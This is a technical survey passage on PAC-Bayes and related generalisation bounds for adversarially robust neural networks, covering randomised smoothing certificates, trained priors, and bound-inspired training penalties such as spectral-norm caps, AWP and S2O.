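The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is all ones. Sharpness is the largest increase in the loss within a small neighbourhood of the weights, and the input-gradient norm is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image. Margins here are differences between probabilities, and the inverse squared margin uses the 10th percentile of the margins on the training images. The last column includes only networks whose average cross-entropy on attacked training images is at most 1.5. This excludes networks whose robust gap is near zero because they fail under attack on both training and test images.

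The product of spectral norms, the part of $\Phi$ that grows exponentially with depth, has almost no relation to the robust gap. This is evidence against Xiao and colleagues' explanation but doesn't refute it, because their claim concerns $\Phi$ relative to the margin. Kim and colleagues tested the product alone, and we saw that rescaling one layer can change this product without changing any prediction. The Frobenius norms are more closely related to the gap once the architecture is fixed. Mixing architectures hides this relation because wider and deeper networks have products in a different range.

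Networks with larger average margins had larger gaps, although a larger margin reduces the penalty in the bound. This is compatible with the theorem, which compares margins at a fixed $\Phi$. In practice, a network that fits its attacked training images more closely changes in many ways at once, and its gap tends to rise with its training accuracy. The average margin also had a correlation of 0.60 with robust accuracy on test images, so networks with larger margins were generally more robust on new images despite their larger gaps. Choosing a network by its gap alone could therefore easily mean choosing a worse one. However, the most robust networks had an average cross-entropy between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images, and fitting more closely than that seemed to reduce robustness.

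Kim and colleagues also varied one training choice at a time and found that the correlations scattered widely around their averages. For the product of spectral norms, changing the number of attack steps gave an average $\tau$ of $0.11\pm0.99$. Part of this scatter arises because there were only two options for the number of steps, so each comparison involves two networks and $\tau$ can only be 1 or −1. An average near zero then requires a standard deviation near 1. But batch size had four options, and its scatter was also large ($0.13\pm0.47$).

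All these gaps were measured under ten-step PGD, so they are specific to that attack. Kim and colleagues compared PGD gaps with AutoAttack gaps for 30 public networks and found a nearly linear relation, with two exceptions. They also repeated the correlation study on more than 100 public networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The margin and input-gradient results held up on all three datasets. The path norm did worse, with a $\tau$ of only 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. Among networks of the same architecture, $\tau$ reached 0.24 and 0.55, respectively.

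Studies of ordinary training had already given reasons for caution. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) found, across more than 10,000 networks, that many norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation, especially when the training procedure adds randomness. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested whether measures predict the direction of change in every experimental setting, rather than only on average, and none of the 24 it examined did. For sharpness, even the sign of the correlation depends on the definition. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), $\tau$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.28 for standard sharpness, but from −0.50 to −0.05 for versions that adapt to the size of the weights.

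*Position* (2025) adds a simple test. Modest changes to the optimiser or the stopping rule usually have little effect on how well a network generalises, so they should also have little effect on a measure that captures the cause of generalisation. Many measures fail this test, which makes it hard to interpret them causally. A more direct way to study cause is to change the norms deliberately and measure how the generalisation gap responds, as Farnia and colleagues did by capping spectral norms during training.

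*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) proposes a different candidate. It argues that existing robust bounds describe a network at one moment and so can't explain how robust overfitting develops. It treats the weights during training as random and uses their distribution as the posterior $Q$. The resulting bound contains the term $\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$, where $H$ describes the curvature of the adversarial loss and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. This term is large when the weights fluctuate in directions where the loss curves steeply.

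When the learning rate drops, the cloud contracts in the steep directions and the term falls, which matches the sudden jump in robust test accuracy. As training continues, the curvature keeps growing and eventually outweighs the contraction. If the variance fell to a tenth and the curvature then grew twentyfold, the term would be twice its original size. This could also explain why sharpness alone predicts so little, since the effect of curvature depends on how much the weights fluctuate. However, the explanation relies on a Gaussian cloud and a quadratic approximation of the loss. Like the argument about $\Phi$, it is also weakened by inferring causes from the terms of an upper bound.

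### Rademacher and covering-number bounds

Besides PAC-Bayes, norm-based bounds can be proved using Rademacher complexity or covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in a class lies within a distance $\eta$ of at least one of them. Xiao and colleagues say that the tightest norm-based bound for ordinary error comes from a 2017 covering-number proof by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and that the PAC-Bayes bound is almost as tight and simpler to prove.

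The early Rademacher bounds for robust error covered linear classifiers and two-layer networks, and for deeper networks researchers used substitute losses. Later covering-number bounds handle deep networks, but they are notably larger than the bounds for ordinary error. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their bound is tighter than all of these because each of the others exceeds the 2017 bound for ordinary error. That isn't quite enough, since the 2017 bound is slightly smaller than the PAC-Bayes one and another bound could lie between the two.

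*Does Order Matter* shows that an adversary can also add very little to the Rademacher complexity of a different class of functions. It considers predictors with values between −1 and 1 whose output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between inputs, and measures their squared error. Under attack, the largest squared error at an input occurs at either the highest or the lowest value that the predictor takes in the ball around it. As functions of the input, these two values also change by at most $L$ times the distance, so both functions belong to the original class. The robust loss is the larger of two ordinary losses, so its Rademacher complexity is at most twice that of the ordinary loss, whatever the radius of the ball.

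As in Xiao and colleagues' theorem, almost all of the bound's size comes from the very large class of predictors, and very little from the adversary. The paper's limit on the logarithm of the class's covering number grows like $(1/\eta)^n$ for inputs with $n$ coordinates, so for CIFAR-10 images, halving $\eta$ multiplies the limit by $2^{3072}$. A finer analysis counts only the predictors with small robust loss, since training is likely to find those. In this analysis, the radius does affect the order of the paper's lower limit on how steep a predictor must be to fit noisy labels.

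## Bounds below one through smoothing and trained priors

The robust bounds computed for VGG-19 ranged from about 32,000 on MNIST to over ten trillion on CIFAR-100. For a random network, the plain PAC-Bayes inequality can give bounds below 1, but only if we can compute an upper bound on the empirical robust error and the posterior is close to the prior.

Staying close to the prior is hard for a large network. Suppose the prior and the posterior both give every weight Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If training moves each weight by just $\sigma_w$, the KL term is half the number of weights. For a network with 41 million weights that is about 20 million, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. With an empirical robust error of 0.40, the KL term would have to stay below about $0.75m$ for the bound to beat 0.9, the error rate of guessing among ten classes. (We use 0.9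 as the yardstick because the kl form never exceeds 1, so every bound in that form looks non-vacuous.)

Mustafa and colleagues used randomised smoothing to meet the first requirement and a trained prior to meet the second. They describe their results as the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for neural networks under attack. The bounds of Viallard and colleagues were also often below 1, but they applied to votes of decision trees and an averaged risk.

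### The certified radius of a smoothed classifier

Testing a classifier on randomly perturbed copies of an image can't prove that it is robust at that image. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. It can start from any base classifier $f$, and it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_x$ to every coordinate of the input $x$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ predicts most often on these noisy copies. A small change to $x$ barely changes the distribution of the copies, so it has little effect on how often $f$ predicts each class.

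Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far $x$ can move. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Let $z(p)$ be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Then $g$ gives the same answer at every point closer to $x$ than

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_x}{2}\big(z(p_A)-z(p_B)\big).$$

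To see why, suppose an adversary moves $x$ by a vector $v$, which moves the centre of the cloud. We know how often $f$ outputs $A$ on the old cloud but not where, so we must assume the worst arrangement, which puts the other outputs where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities depends only on the position along $v$, so the worst $f$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to $v$ and outputs $A$ on the near side.

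This boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma_x z(p_A)$ from $x$, and the move brings the centre closer to it by $\|v\|$. The quantile for $A$ therefore falls from $z(p_A)$ to $z(p_A)-\|v\|/\sigma_x$ at worst. By the same argument, the runner-up's quantile rises to $z(p_B)+\|v\|/\sigma_x$ at most. These two bounds are equal at $\|v\|=\rho$, so $A$ remains the most probable class for any smaller $\|v\|$.

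With $\sigma_x=0.5$, the formula gives these radii:

| Top class | Runner-up | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to a network of any size. No stronger guarantee is possible if we know only the two probabilities, because the prediction of the classifier with the flat boundary changes just beyond $\rho$.

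For a neural network, we have to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use a small batch of noisy copies to guess the top class, then a large batch of $N$ copies to compute a lower confidence limit on $p_A$. The limit exceeds $p_A$ with probability at most $\alpha$. They replace $p_B$ with one minus the limit, which can only shrink the radius.

The number of copies limits the radius we can certify. Even if all $N$ copies get the same answer, the lower limit on $p_A$ is only $\alpha^{1/N}$. With the values that Mustafa and colleagues use, $\sigma_x=0.5$, $\alpha=0.001$ and $N=10{,}000$, the largest possible radius is 1.60. An adversary who may change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 can move it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so these settings cannot certify any image against the attack used in most of the experiments above.

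On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the test images they tried as correctly classified at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A perturbation of length 1 can change a hundred pixels by 25 steps each on the 0 to 255 scale. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The network with the best result at radius 0.5 classified 67% of unperturbed images correctly, while the one with the best result at radius 3 classified 44% correctly.

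### Counting uncertified examples as errors

Each of these certificates applies to one image and gives no guarantee for new images. To obtain one, Mustafa and colleagues define a certified loss for a network with weights $w$ and smoothed version $g_w$. The loss on $(x,y)$ is 0 if $g_w(x)=y$ and the certified radius at $x$ is at least $\varepsilon$, and 1 otherwise.

This loss is never smaller than the robust loss of $g_w$. If the radius is at least $\varepsilon$, the answer is the same throughout the ball and the two losses agree. If the radius is smaller, the certified loss is 1, which is the largest value that the robust loss can take. The certified loss also lies between 0 and 1 and depends on one example and one classifier, so the PAC-Bayes inequality applies to it. Write $\hat C(Q)$ for the average certified loss over the sample and over $w$ drawn from $Q$, and $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(a,c)$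 for the largest $b$ with $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\le c$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

$$R(Q)\le\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat C(Q),\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}\right).$$

Here $R(Q)$ is the exact robust error of the smoothed networks, under an adversary who sees which $w$ we drew. Noise in the weights makes the classifier random, as in any PAC-Bayes bound. Each smoothed network also adds noise to its input, which it averages out by taking a vote over the noisy copies.

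The certified loss counts an image as an error whenever we can't certify it, even if no perturbation would make the network misclassify it. A network with a true robust error of 0.2 and a certified loss of 0.4 therefore gets a bound above 0.4.

Certifying the random networks without smoothing their inputs is difficult for two reasons. Exact verification programs don't scale to networks of this size, and adding noise to the weights can make a classifier easier to attack, as Mustafa and colleagues show in the linear case. An adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ can lower the score $w\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Adding noise to $w$ leaves the average score unchanged but makes the weight vector longer. With 784 inputs, a weight vector of length 1 and noise of 0.05 per weight, the typical length becomes about 1.7, so the same adversary can lower the score by about 70% more. Smoothing the input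 limits this effect, because $z$ of the class probability can change by at most $1/\sigma_x$ per unit of distance, whatever the weights are.

### Corrections for sampling

The average $\hat C(Q)$ still involves infinitely many networks and noisy copies. Mustafa and colleagues draw $t=300$ networks from $Q$, run the certification procedure on every network-image pair, and compute the fraction $\hat c$ of pairs that fail. Two corrections turn $\hat c$ into an upper bound on $\hat C(Q)$.

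First, each certificate is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, so roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs may have passed by mistake. Bernstein's inequality limits how far the actual fraction can exceed $\alpha$, and adds

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{\delta''}}{mt}}+\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\delta''}}{3mt}.$$

Second, the 300 networks may be better than the average network in $Q$. Applying $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}$ once more covers this. With probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'-\delta''$,

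$$R(Q)\le\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\Big(\hat c+\alpha+\eta,\ \frac{\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}}{t}\Big),\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}\right).$$

The first correction is tiny because Mustafa and colleagues set all three failure probabilities to 0.01 and compute the CIFAR-10 bound on 15,000 images, which makes $\alpha+\eta$ about 0.001. The second correction is much larger and raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.49 if 40% of the pairs fail.

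The paper's main text states this theorem with $m$ instead of $t$ in the inner fraction and leaves out $\alpha$. The appendix restates it correctly. The difference matters because dividing by 15,000 instead of 300 would raise the estimate only to 0.41, but a large training sample can't make up for having tried only a few networks. The paper doesn't specify which version its plots use, so the plotted bounds may be several points too low.

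The sampling also requires a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 certificate uses 100 copies to guess the class and 10,000 to certify it, which takes about 45 billion passes through the network. Training and certification together took roughly 30 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

### Training the posterior

The kl form has no closed expression that we could differentiate, so training needs a substitute. Mustafa and colleagues use the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound. It rests on the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\ge(b-a)^2/2b$, which holds for $a\le b$. If $c$ is the right-hand side of the kl form, we get $b-a\le\sqrt{2bc}$. This is a quadratic inequality in $\sqrt b$, and its solution is

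$$b\le\left(\sqrt{a+\frac c2}+\sqrt{\frac c2}\right)^2.$$

Each training step then works as follows.

1. Draw weight noise at the current noise levels and add it to the current mean weights.
2. For each image in the batch, draw four patterns of input noise. Run ten steps of PGD to find one perturbation that raises the loss of the network's average output over the four noisy copies.
3. Compute the quadratic bound on the attacked, noisy images, with cross-entropy in place of the 0-1 loss, and update the mean weights and the noise levels by gradient descent.

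The final guarantee holds for every posterior, however we found it, so it remains valid even though PGD may miss the worst perturbation and cross-entropy is unbounded. For the same reason, Mustafa and colleagues could multiply the KL term by 0.1 during training and still use the full term in the certificate.

### Weight noise in place of spectral norms

Why is this bound so much smaller than the spectral ones? If $P$ scatters the weights around the starting point $w_0$ and $Q$ around the trained weights $w$, the penalty is of order

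$$\sqrt{\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\sigma_w^2\,m}}.$$

Mustafa and colleagues compare this bound with the spectral bound of Xiao and colleagues, which contains the product of the layers' spectral norms in place of $1/\sigma_w$. They suggest that the noise smooths the robust error as a function of the weights, and that this may be the main reason bounds for random networks can be non-trivial.

In the proof of the spectral bound, the spectral norms limit how much weight noise is provably harmless (0.001 for the network with twelve weights). Here we don't need such a proof, because we can try a noise level, measure the certified loss of the noisy networks and keep the level if the loss is acceptable. The two bounds aren't fully comparable, though, since the spectral bound covers the trained network itself and this one covers only its noisy copies.

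### Priors trained on part of the data

With a prior centred on random initial weights, the posterior did no better than random guessing on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, training worked with such a prior, but the gap between the bound and the certified training loss was much larger than with a trained prior.

Mustafa and colleagues split the training set so that they can train the prior on part of it. For CIFAR-10, they train a network in the ordinary way on 70% of the set, or 35,000 images, and centre $P$ on the result. They use the other 15,000 images to train $Q$ and compute the bound. For MNIST, they split the data in half.

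The split keeps the bound valid because $P$ only has to be independent of the sample that appears in the bound. Once $P$ has been trained on the first 35,000 images, it is fixed, and the remaining 15,000 are still independent draws from $D$, so the proof applies with $m=15{,}000$. The bound then fails with probability at most $\delta$ over the draw of those 15,000. This holds whatever the first 35,000 were, so it also holds over the draw of all 50,000. $Q$ may depend on all 50,000 images, but the certified loss in the bound must be computed only on the 15,000.

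Training the prior on 70% of the sample leaves less data for the bound but makes the KL term much smaller. On the full training set of 50,000 images, a KL term of 50,000 gives a ratio $\mathrm{KL}/m$ of 1. If the trained prior reduces the KL term to 500, the ratio on the remaining 15,000 images is 0.033.

Without dropout (switching off random units during training), the prior often reached a training error near 0% while the posterior's stayed at about 50%, probably because the prior had overfitted. A dropout rate of 0.2 gave the best bounds on CIFAR-10. Posterior training failed to converge when the prior's variance parameter, which sets the noise level, exceeded 0.015.

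### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with about 4.8 million parameters. The CIFAR-10 network has thirteen convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 41 million parameters. On both datasets, Mustafa and colleagues report bounds below 1, only slightly above the fraction of test images that fail certification. The gap between the bound and the certified training loss was about the same for both networks, although the CIFAR-10 network has more than eight times as many parameters. This fits the theory, in which the number of parameters affects the bound only through the KL term.

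Adding PGD to the training improved the certified loss without widening the gap much, whereas the ordinary gap grows a great deal when we switch to adversarial training. The KL term limits how far the posterior can move with or without PGD, which probably keeps the gap small. When Mustafa and colleagues removed the KL term from the training objective, the training error improved but the bounds became vacuous.

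Lowering the input noise $\sigma_x$ from 0.5 to 0.25 improved the CIFAR-10 bounds at small radii, but they collapsed at radii of 0.7 and above. The formula for $\rho$ explains the collapse. To certify a radius of 0.7, the network must classify 91.9% of the noisy copies correctly when $\sigma_x=0.5$, but 99.7% when $\sigma_x=0.25$. Training with stronger attacks had the opposite effect, improving the bounds at large radii and worsening them at radii below about 0.2.

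The network must also be trained with noise. Mustafa and colleagues found that networks trained without it had poor certificates even when smoothed afterwards. Those networks were not robust either. Under PGD, unsmoothed networks had a higher error than the certified loss of the smoothed ones. An attack can only underestimate the robust error and a certificate can only overestimate it (apart from rare sampling errors), so the real difference is at least as large.

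These radii may not be directly comparable with those in other papers, because Mustafa and colleagues standardise the images, dividing the colour values by their standard deviation (about 0.25 for CIFAR-10). If they add the noise and measure the radius after this step, a radius of 1 is about 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

### Comparison with a held-out test

If the prior has already learned from 70% of the data, the remaining 15,000 images are much like a test set. With 41 million weights, a KL term of 500 means that the typical weight moved by only 0.5% of $\sigma_w$ between the prior and the posterior, so almost all of the learning happened while the prior was being trained. One could instead stop after training the prior, certify that one network on the 15,000 images, and use ordinary test-set statistics.

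For a single network fixed in advance, the number of images that fail certification has a binomial distribution, so we can compute an exact upper confidence limit on the failure rate. The table does this for the CIFAR-10 settings, assuming that 40% of the images, or of the pairs of a network and an image, fail certification. Each failure probability is 0.01, and every row includes the allowance for faulty certificates.

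| Guarantee | Ceiling on robust error |
|---|---|
| Binomial test bound for one smoothed network | 0.41 |
| PAC-Bayes with $Q=P$, exact average over $Q$ | 0.42 |
| PAC-Bayes with a KL term of 500, exact average over $Q$ | 0.53 |
| PAC-Bayes with a KL term of 500, 300 sampled networks | 0.62 |

The test bound is the tightest, and it needs one network instead of 300. Even if we could compute the average over $Q$ exactly, the posterior's bound at a KL term of 500 would match the test bound only if training on the 15,000 images cut the failure rate from 40% to about 28%. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) likewise describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

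We can compute a PAC-Bayes bound on the same images we used to train the posterior, whereas a test set must stay out of training. This is useful when data are too scarce to set any aside. It is less useful for CIFAR-10, where the posterior can move so little from the prior.

The PAC-Bayes bound also holds for all posteriors at once, so we can compare as many as we like. A test bound is no longer valid if we use the test set to choose among networks, but for a finite list we can correct this by dividing the failure probability by the number of candidates. With a thousand candidates, the correction raises the test bound only from 0.41 to 0.42.

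I think a better reply is that a test can show that a network generalises, but not why. The PAC-Bayes bound ties generalisation to how far training moved the weights, and we can also use it as a training objective. With a trained prior, though, the bound explains only the last, short stretch of training, not why the prior itself did well on new images.

### Certificates for linear regression

Regression predicts a number instead of a class, so its loss has no natural upper limit. In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) handle this with much stronger assumptions, namely that the label is a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise and that the learner starts from a Gaussian prior over the coefficients $\theta$.

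A linear model makes the worst perturbation easy to find. Moving the input a distance $\varepsilon$ along $\theta$ changes the prediction by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, and no other direction does more. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the largest negative log-likelihood inside the ball is therefore

$$\frac{\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

For instance, if the prediction is off by 0.5, the coefficient vector has length 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the adversary can raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.36. Sabanayagam and colleagues define a robust posterior that weights each $\theta$ by its prior density times the exponential of its negative total adversarial loss. This posterior minimises the sum of the average training loss and the KL term, so it is the natural choice for a PAC-Bayes bound.

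The proof uses a limit on how often the loss can be very large, rather than a bound on the loss itself. The resulting certificate contains a constant that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The synthetic experiment has five inputs, noise variance 1/9, true coefficients of squared length 0.5 and prior variance 0.01. If we take $\varepsilon=0.1$ and inputs with an average squared length of 1, the constant is about 7.6. The true coefficients have an adversarial loss of only about 0.5, so the certificate stays far above the loss however much data we collect. The constant also depends on the length of the true coefficients, which we wouldn't know in practice, so the certificate is quite different from a distribution-free bound.

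The robust posterior helps a little on real data. On seven standard regression datasets with $\varepsilon=0.1$, its average loss under attack was always lower than that of the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The largest improvement was on predicting the age of abalone, where the loss fell from 1.254 to 1.218. On some of the others, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Without an attack, the robust posterior's loss was slightly higher than the ordinary posterior's on five datasets and slightly lower on two.

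### Certificates for smoothed majority votes

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, apply smoothing to a majority vote over noisy networks, with noise of the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in the weights and the inputs. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ now measured over both kinds of noise, the vote is constant within the radius

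$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big)}.$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this gives 0.90, compared with 1.16 from the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

Their theorem, stated for ReLU networks and two classes, bounds the vote's error on new data even if an adversary moves each input anywhere within that input's certified radius. But this radius varies between inputs, and can be close to zero if the vote is nearly tied. So unlike the bound of Mustafa and colleagues, the theorem doesn't limit the robust error at a fixed $\varepsilon$. The error it bounds could be low even if the vote has almost no robustness on many inputs.

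The theorem also requires the noise to be small enough to leave the outputs nearly unchanged, so it again depends on the spectral norms. For three layers of width 100, each with spectral norm 1, inputs with 784 coordinates and length at most 1, and a margin of 1, the theorem allows noise of only about 0.00005. An input with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 then has a radius of about 0.00008. If each layer has a squared Frobenius norm of 10, the penalty for 60,000 examples is about 1,400.

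In their experiments, Jin and colleagues choose the noise differently, taking the largest amount that lowers accuracy by about 2% on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets. The certified radii still hold for the individual test images, but the generalisation bound may not apply at that noise level. Penalising the spectral norms during training increased the certified radii modestly on all four datasets, including ImageNet, while accuracy stayed high. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) extends the PAC-Bayes analysis to the class on which a smoothed classifier does worst, since an average over all classes can hide poor performance on that class.

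### Possible improvements

In *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023) note that their bounds cover only random networks and only Euclidean perturbations, and that they need a lot of sampling. In practice the average over sampled networks settled quickly, which suggests that a correction based on the observed variation could be much smaller than the nine points computed above.

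Some tools from recent work on ordinary error might carry over to robust error. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several forms of the PAC-Bayes inequality on language models that judge whether text is safe. The choice of form made a measurable difference, and a generalised version of a bound due to Olivier Catoni was the tightest. The certified loss lies between 0 and 1, so forms of the inequality for bounded losses apply to it unchanged.

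*Bound to Disagree* (2026) addresses the restriction to random networks, again for ordinary error. It bounds the original network's error through a surrogate, a second model that is easier to certify. To apply this method to robust error, we would also have to bound how often the two models disagree somewhere in the ball around an input. Smoothing both models would make that possible, since each would then have a certified radius.

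## Using the bound to choose how to train

A bound on robust error depends on the trained weights, so making the bound smaller during training might produce better networks. Researchers have built several training methods on this idea, and some clearly raise robust accuracy. Whether that improvement is due to the bound depends on which of three claims we mean.

- The bound ranks training choices. Among several trained networks, the one with the lowest bound also has the lowest robust error on new data. To show this, we would need both numbers for many networks.
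- The bound works as a training objective. We minimise the bound itself, so the theory sets the strength of every term. The evidence would be a lower robust test error than other objectives give, without further tuning.
- The bound is a source of ideas for penalties. Someone picks out one term, turns it into a penalty and tunes its strength on held-out images. A fair comparison with other penalties is enough here, and it doesn't matter if the bound is vacuous.

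The correlation studies are already evidence against ranking networks by their spectral norms. Training a smoothed network on its own certificate comes close to using the bound as an objective, although Mustafa and colleagues reduce the KL term to a tenth of its value during training. The methods below mostly use the bound to derive penalties for the training loss.

### Capping the spectral norms

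In the 2018 theorem for specific attacks, the penalty grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms, so Farnia and colleagues limit these norms during adversarial training. If a layer's norm $s$ exceeds a cap $c$, they multiply its weights by $c/s$. They find $s$ by power iteration, which repeatedly passes a vector through the layer and back through its transpose until the vector points in the direction the layer stretches most. One pass per training step is enough because the weights change so little between steps.

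The method doesn't use the Frobenius norms or the margin, and the theorem doesn't determine the cap. Farnia and colleagues tried four to six caps for each network and kept the one with the highest accuracy on 500 validation images. To test the ranking claim directly, one would compute the bound at each cap and check whether it is lowest at the cap they kept.

On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the cap raised adversarial test accuracy by 9 points under FGM, 11 under PGD and 4 under the attack with a quadratic penalty. Farnia and colleagues tried 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, 32 of them with adversarial training. Accuracy under attack rose in 27 of those 32 and stayed the same, to the nearest point, in the other five. The lack of any fall is less impressive because "no cap" was one of the options.

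The cap often lowered training accuracy, as it would if it worked only by limiting what a network can fit. But for a network with two hidden layers under FGM, it raised training accuracy from 57% to 66% and test accuracy from 36% to 49%. There the cap must also have helped the optimiser find better weights, an effect that generalisation bounds don't describe.

### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, extends adversarial training from the images to the weights. Let $J(w)$ be the average cross-entropy on the attacked training images. AWP minimises

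$$\max_{\|v\|\le r} J(w+v).$$

Each training step perturbs the images adversarially, then moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and computes the update at those new weights.

Wang and colleagues relate AWP to the square-root form of the bound. AWP replaces the bound's average loss over networks drawn from $Q$ with the loss of the worst network nearby. It also replaces the square-root term, including the KL term, with a constant that does not affect training.

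Replacing the average with a maximum makes a large difference. Suppose $w$ is a minimum of $J$. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $w$, are the curvatures of the loss in different directions. Random noise of typical length $r$ raises the loss by about $r^2/2$ times the average eigenvalue, while the worst perturbation of length $r$ raises it by about $r^2/2$ times the largest. If one direction in a million has curvature 100 and the others are flat, the two increases are $0.00005\,r^2$ and $50\,r^2$. AWP therefore acts on a few high-curvature directions, which may contribute almost nothing to the average in the bound.

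### Penalising correlated weights

The proofs of the spectral bounds add independent noise to every weight. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022) consider independence unrealistic and, in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, derive a bound for noise that is correlated within each layer. If $R_l$ is the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$, the new bound contains the term $-\sum_l\ln\det R_l$. A layer with two weights contributes 0 to this term if the noise in the weights is independent and 1.66 if its correlation is 0.9. Correlation also enlarges the term that contains the spectral norms.

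The S2O method adds a penalty on correlation to adversarial training. It estimates the correlations with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. In the extended 2026 version, *S2O*, the penalty is the Frobenius norm of a normalised covariance matrix of each layer's outputs. The penalty uses no other part of the bound. The 2022 paper builds on the bound of Farnia and colleagues and the 2026 paper on the tighter bound of Xiao and colleagues, but both penalise correlation.

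The penalty may still help, but this derivation gives us no reason to expect it to. The correlations belong to the noise in the proof, which we are free to choose. For any trained network, independent noise makes both correlation terms as small as possible and gives back the earlier bound. Two networks with the same $\Phi$ and the same margins therefore have the same guarantee, however correlated their weights look under the Laplace approximation.

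### The linear form of the bound

AWP and S2O both start from the square-root form, which is awkward to minimise over $Q$. Wang and colleagues use a linear form instead. Xu and Zhang state it with explicit constants, following Olivier Catoni. Choose a number $\beta>0$ before seeing the sample (it has nothing to do with the spectral norm $\beta$ used earlier). For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

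$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\beta}+\frac{\beta}{8m}.$$

A larger $\beta$ reduces the weight on the KL term but increases the last term. In the earlier example with $m=60{,}000$, a KL term of 5,000 and $\delta=0.05$, the best $\beta$ is about 49,000, which gives a penalty of 0.204, the same as the square-root form. Setting $\beta=m$ gives 0.208, whereas $\beta=\sqrt m$ gives about 20. To try several values of $\beta$, we again have to split $\delta$ among them.

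For a fixed $\beta$, the $Q$ that minimises the right-hand side has density proportional to $p(h)\,e^{-\beta\hat R(h)}$, because the change-of-measure inequality becomes an equality for this distribution when $\varphi=-\beta\hat R$. Sampling from it is impractical for a large network, so Wang and colleagues consider only Gaussian posteriors.

### From the linear form to a curvature penalty

Let $P$ give every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Let $Q$ be centred at the trained weights $w$, with variance $\sigma_n^2$ for weight number $n$. Then

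$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma_0^2}+\frac12\sum_n\left(\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_0^2}-1-\ln\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right).$$

Wang and colleagues use $J$ as the loss and expand it to second order around $w$. The first-order term averages to zero, because the noise has mean zero, so the average loss is about $J(w)+\frac12\sum_n\sigma_n^2H_{nn}$. Adding $\mathrm{KL}/\beta$ and setting the derivative with respect to each $\sigma_n^2$ to zero gives

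$$\frac1{\sigma_n^2}=\frac1{\sigma_0^2}+\beta H_{nn}.$$

A weight to which the loss is very sensitive therefore gets little noise. Putting these variances back leaves

$$J(w)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}+\frac1{2\beta}\sum_n\ln\big(1+\beta\sigma_0^2H_{nn}\big).$$

Finally, they replace $\ln(1+x)$ with $x$ to get the training objective

$$J(w)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

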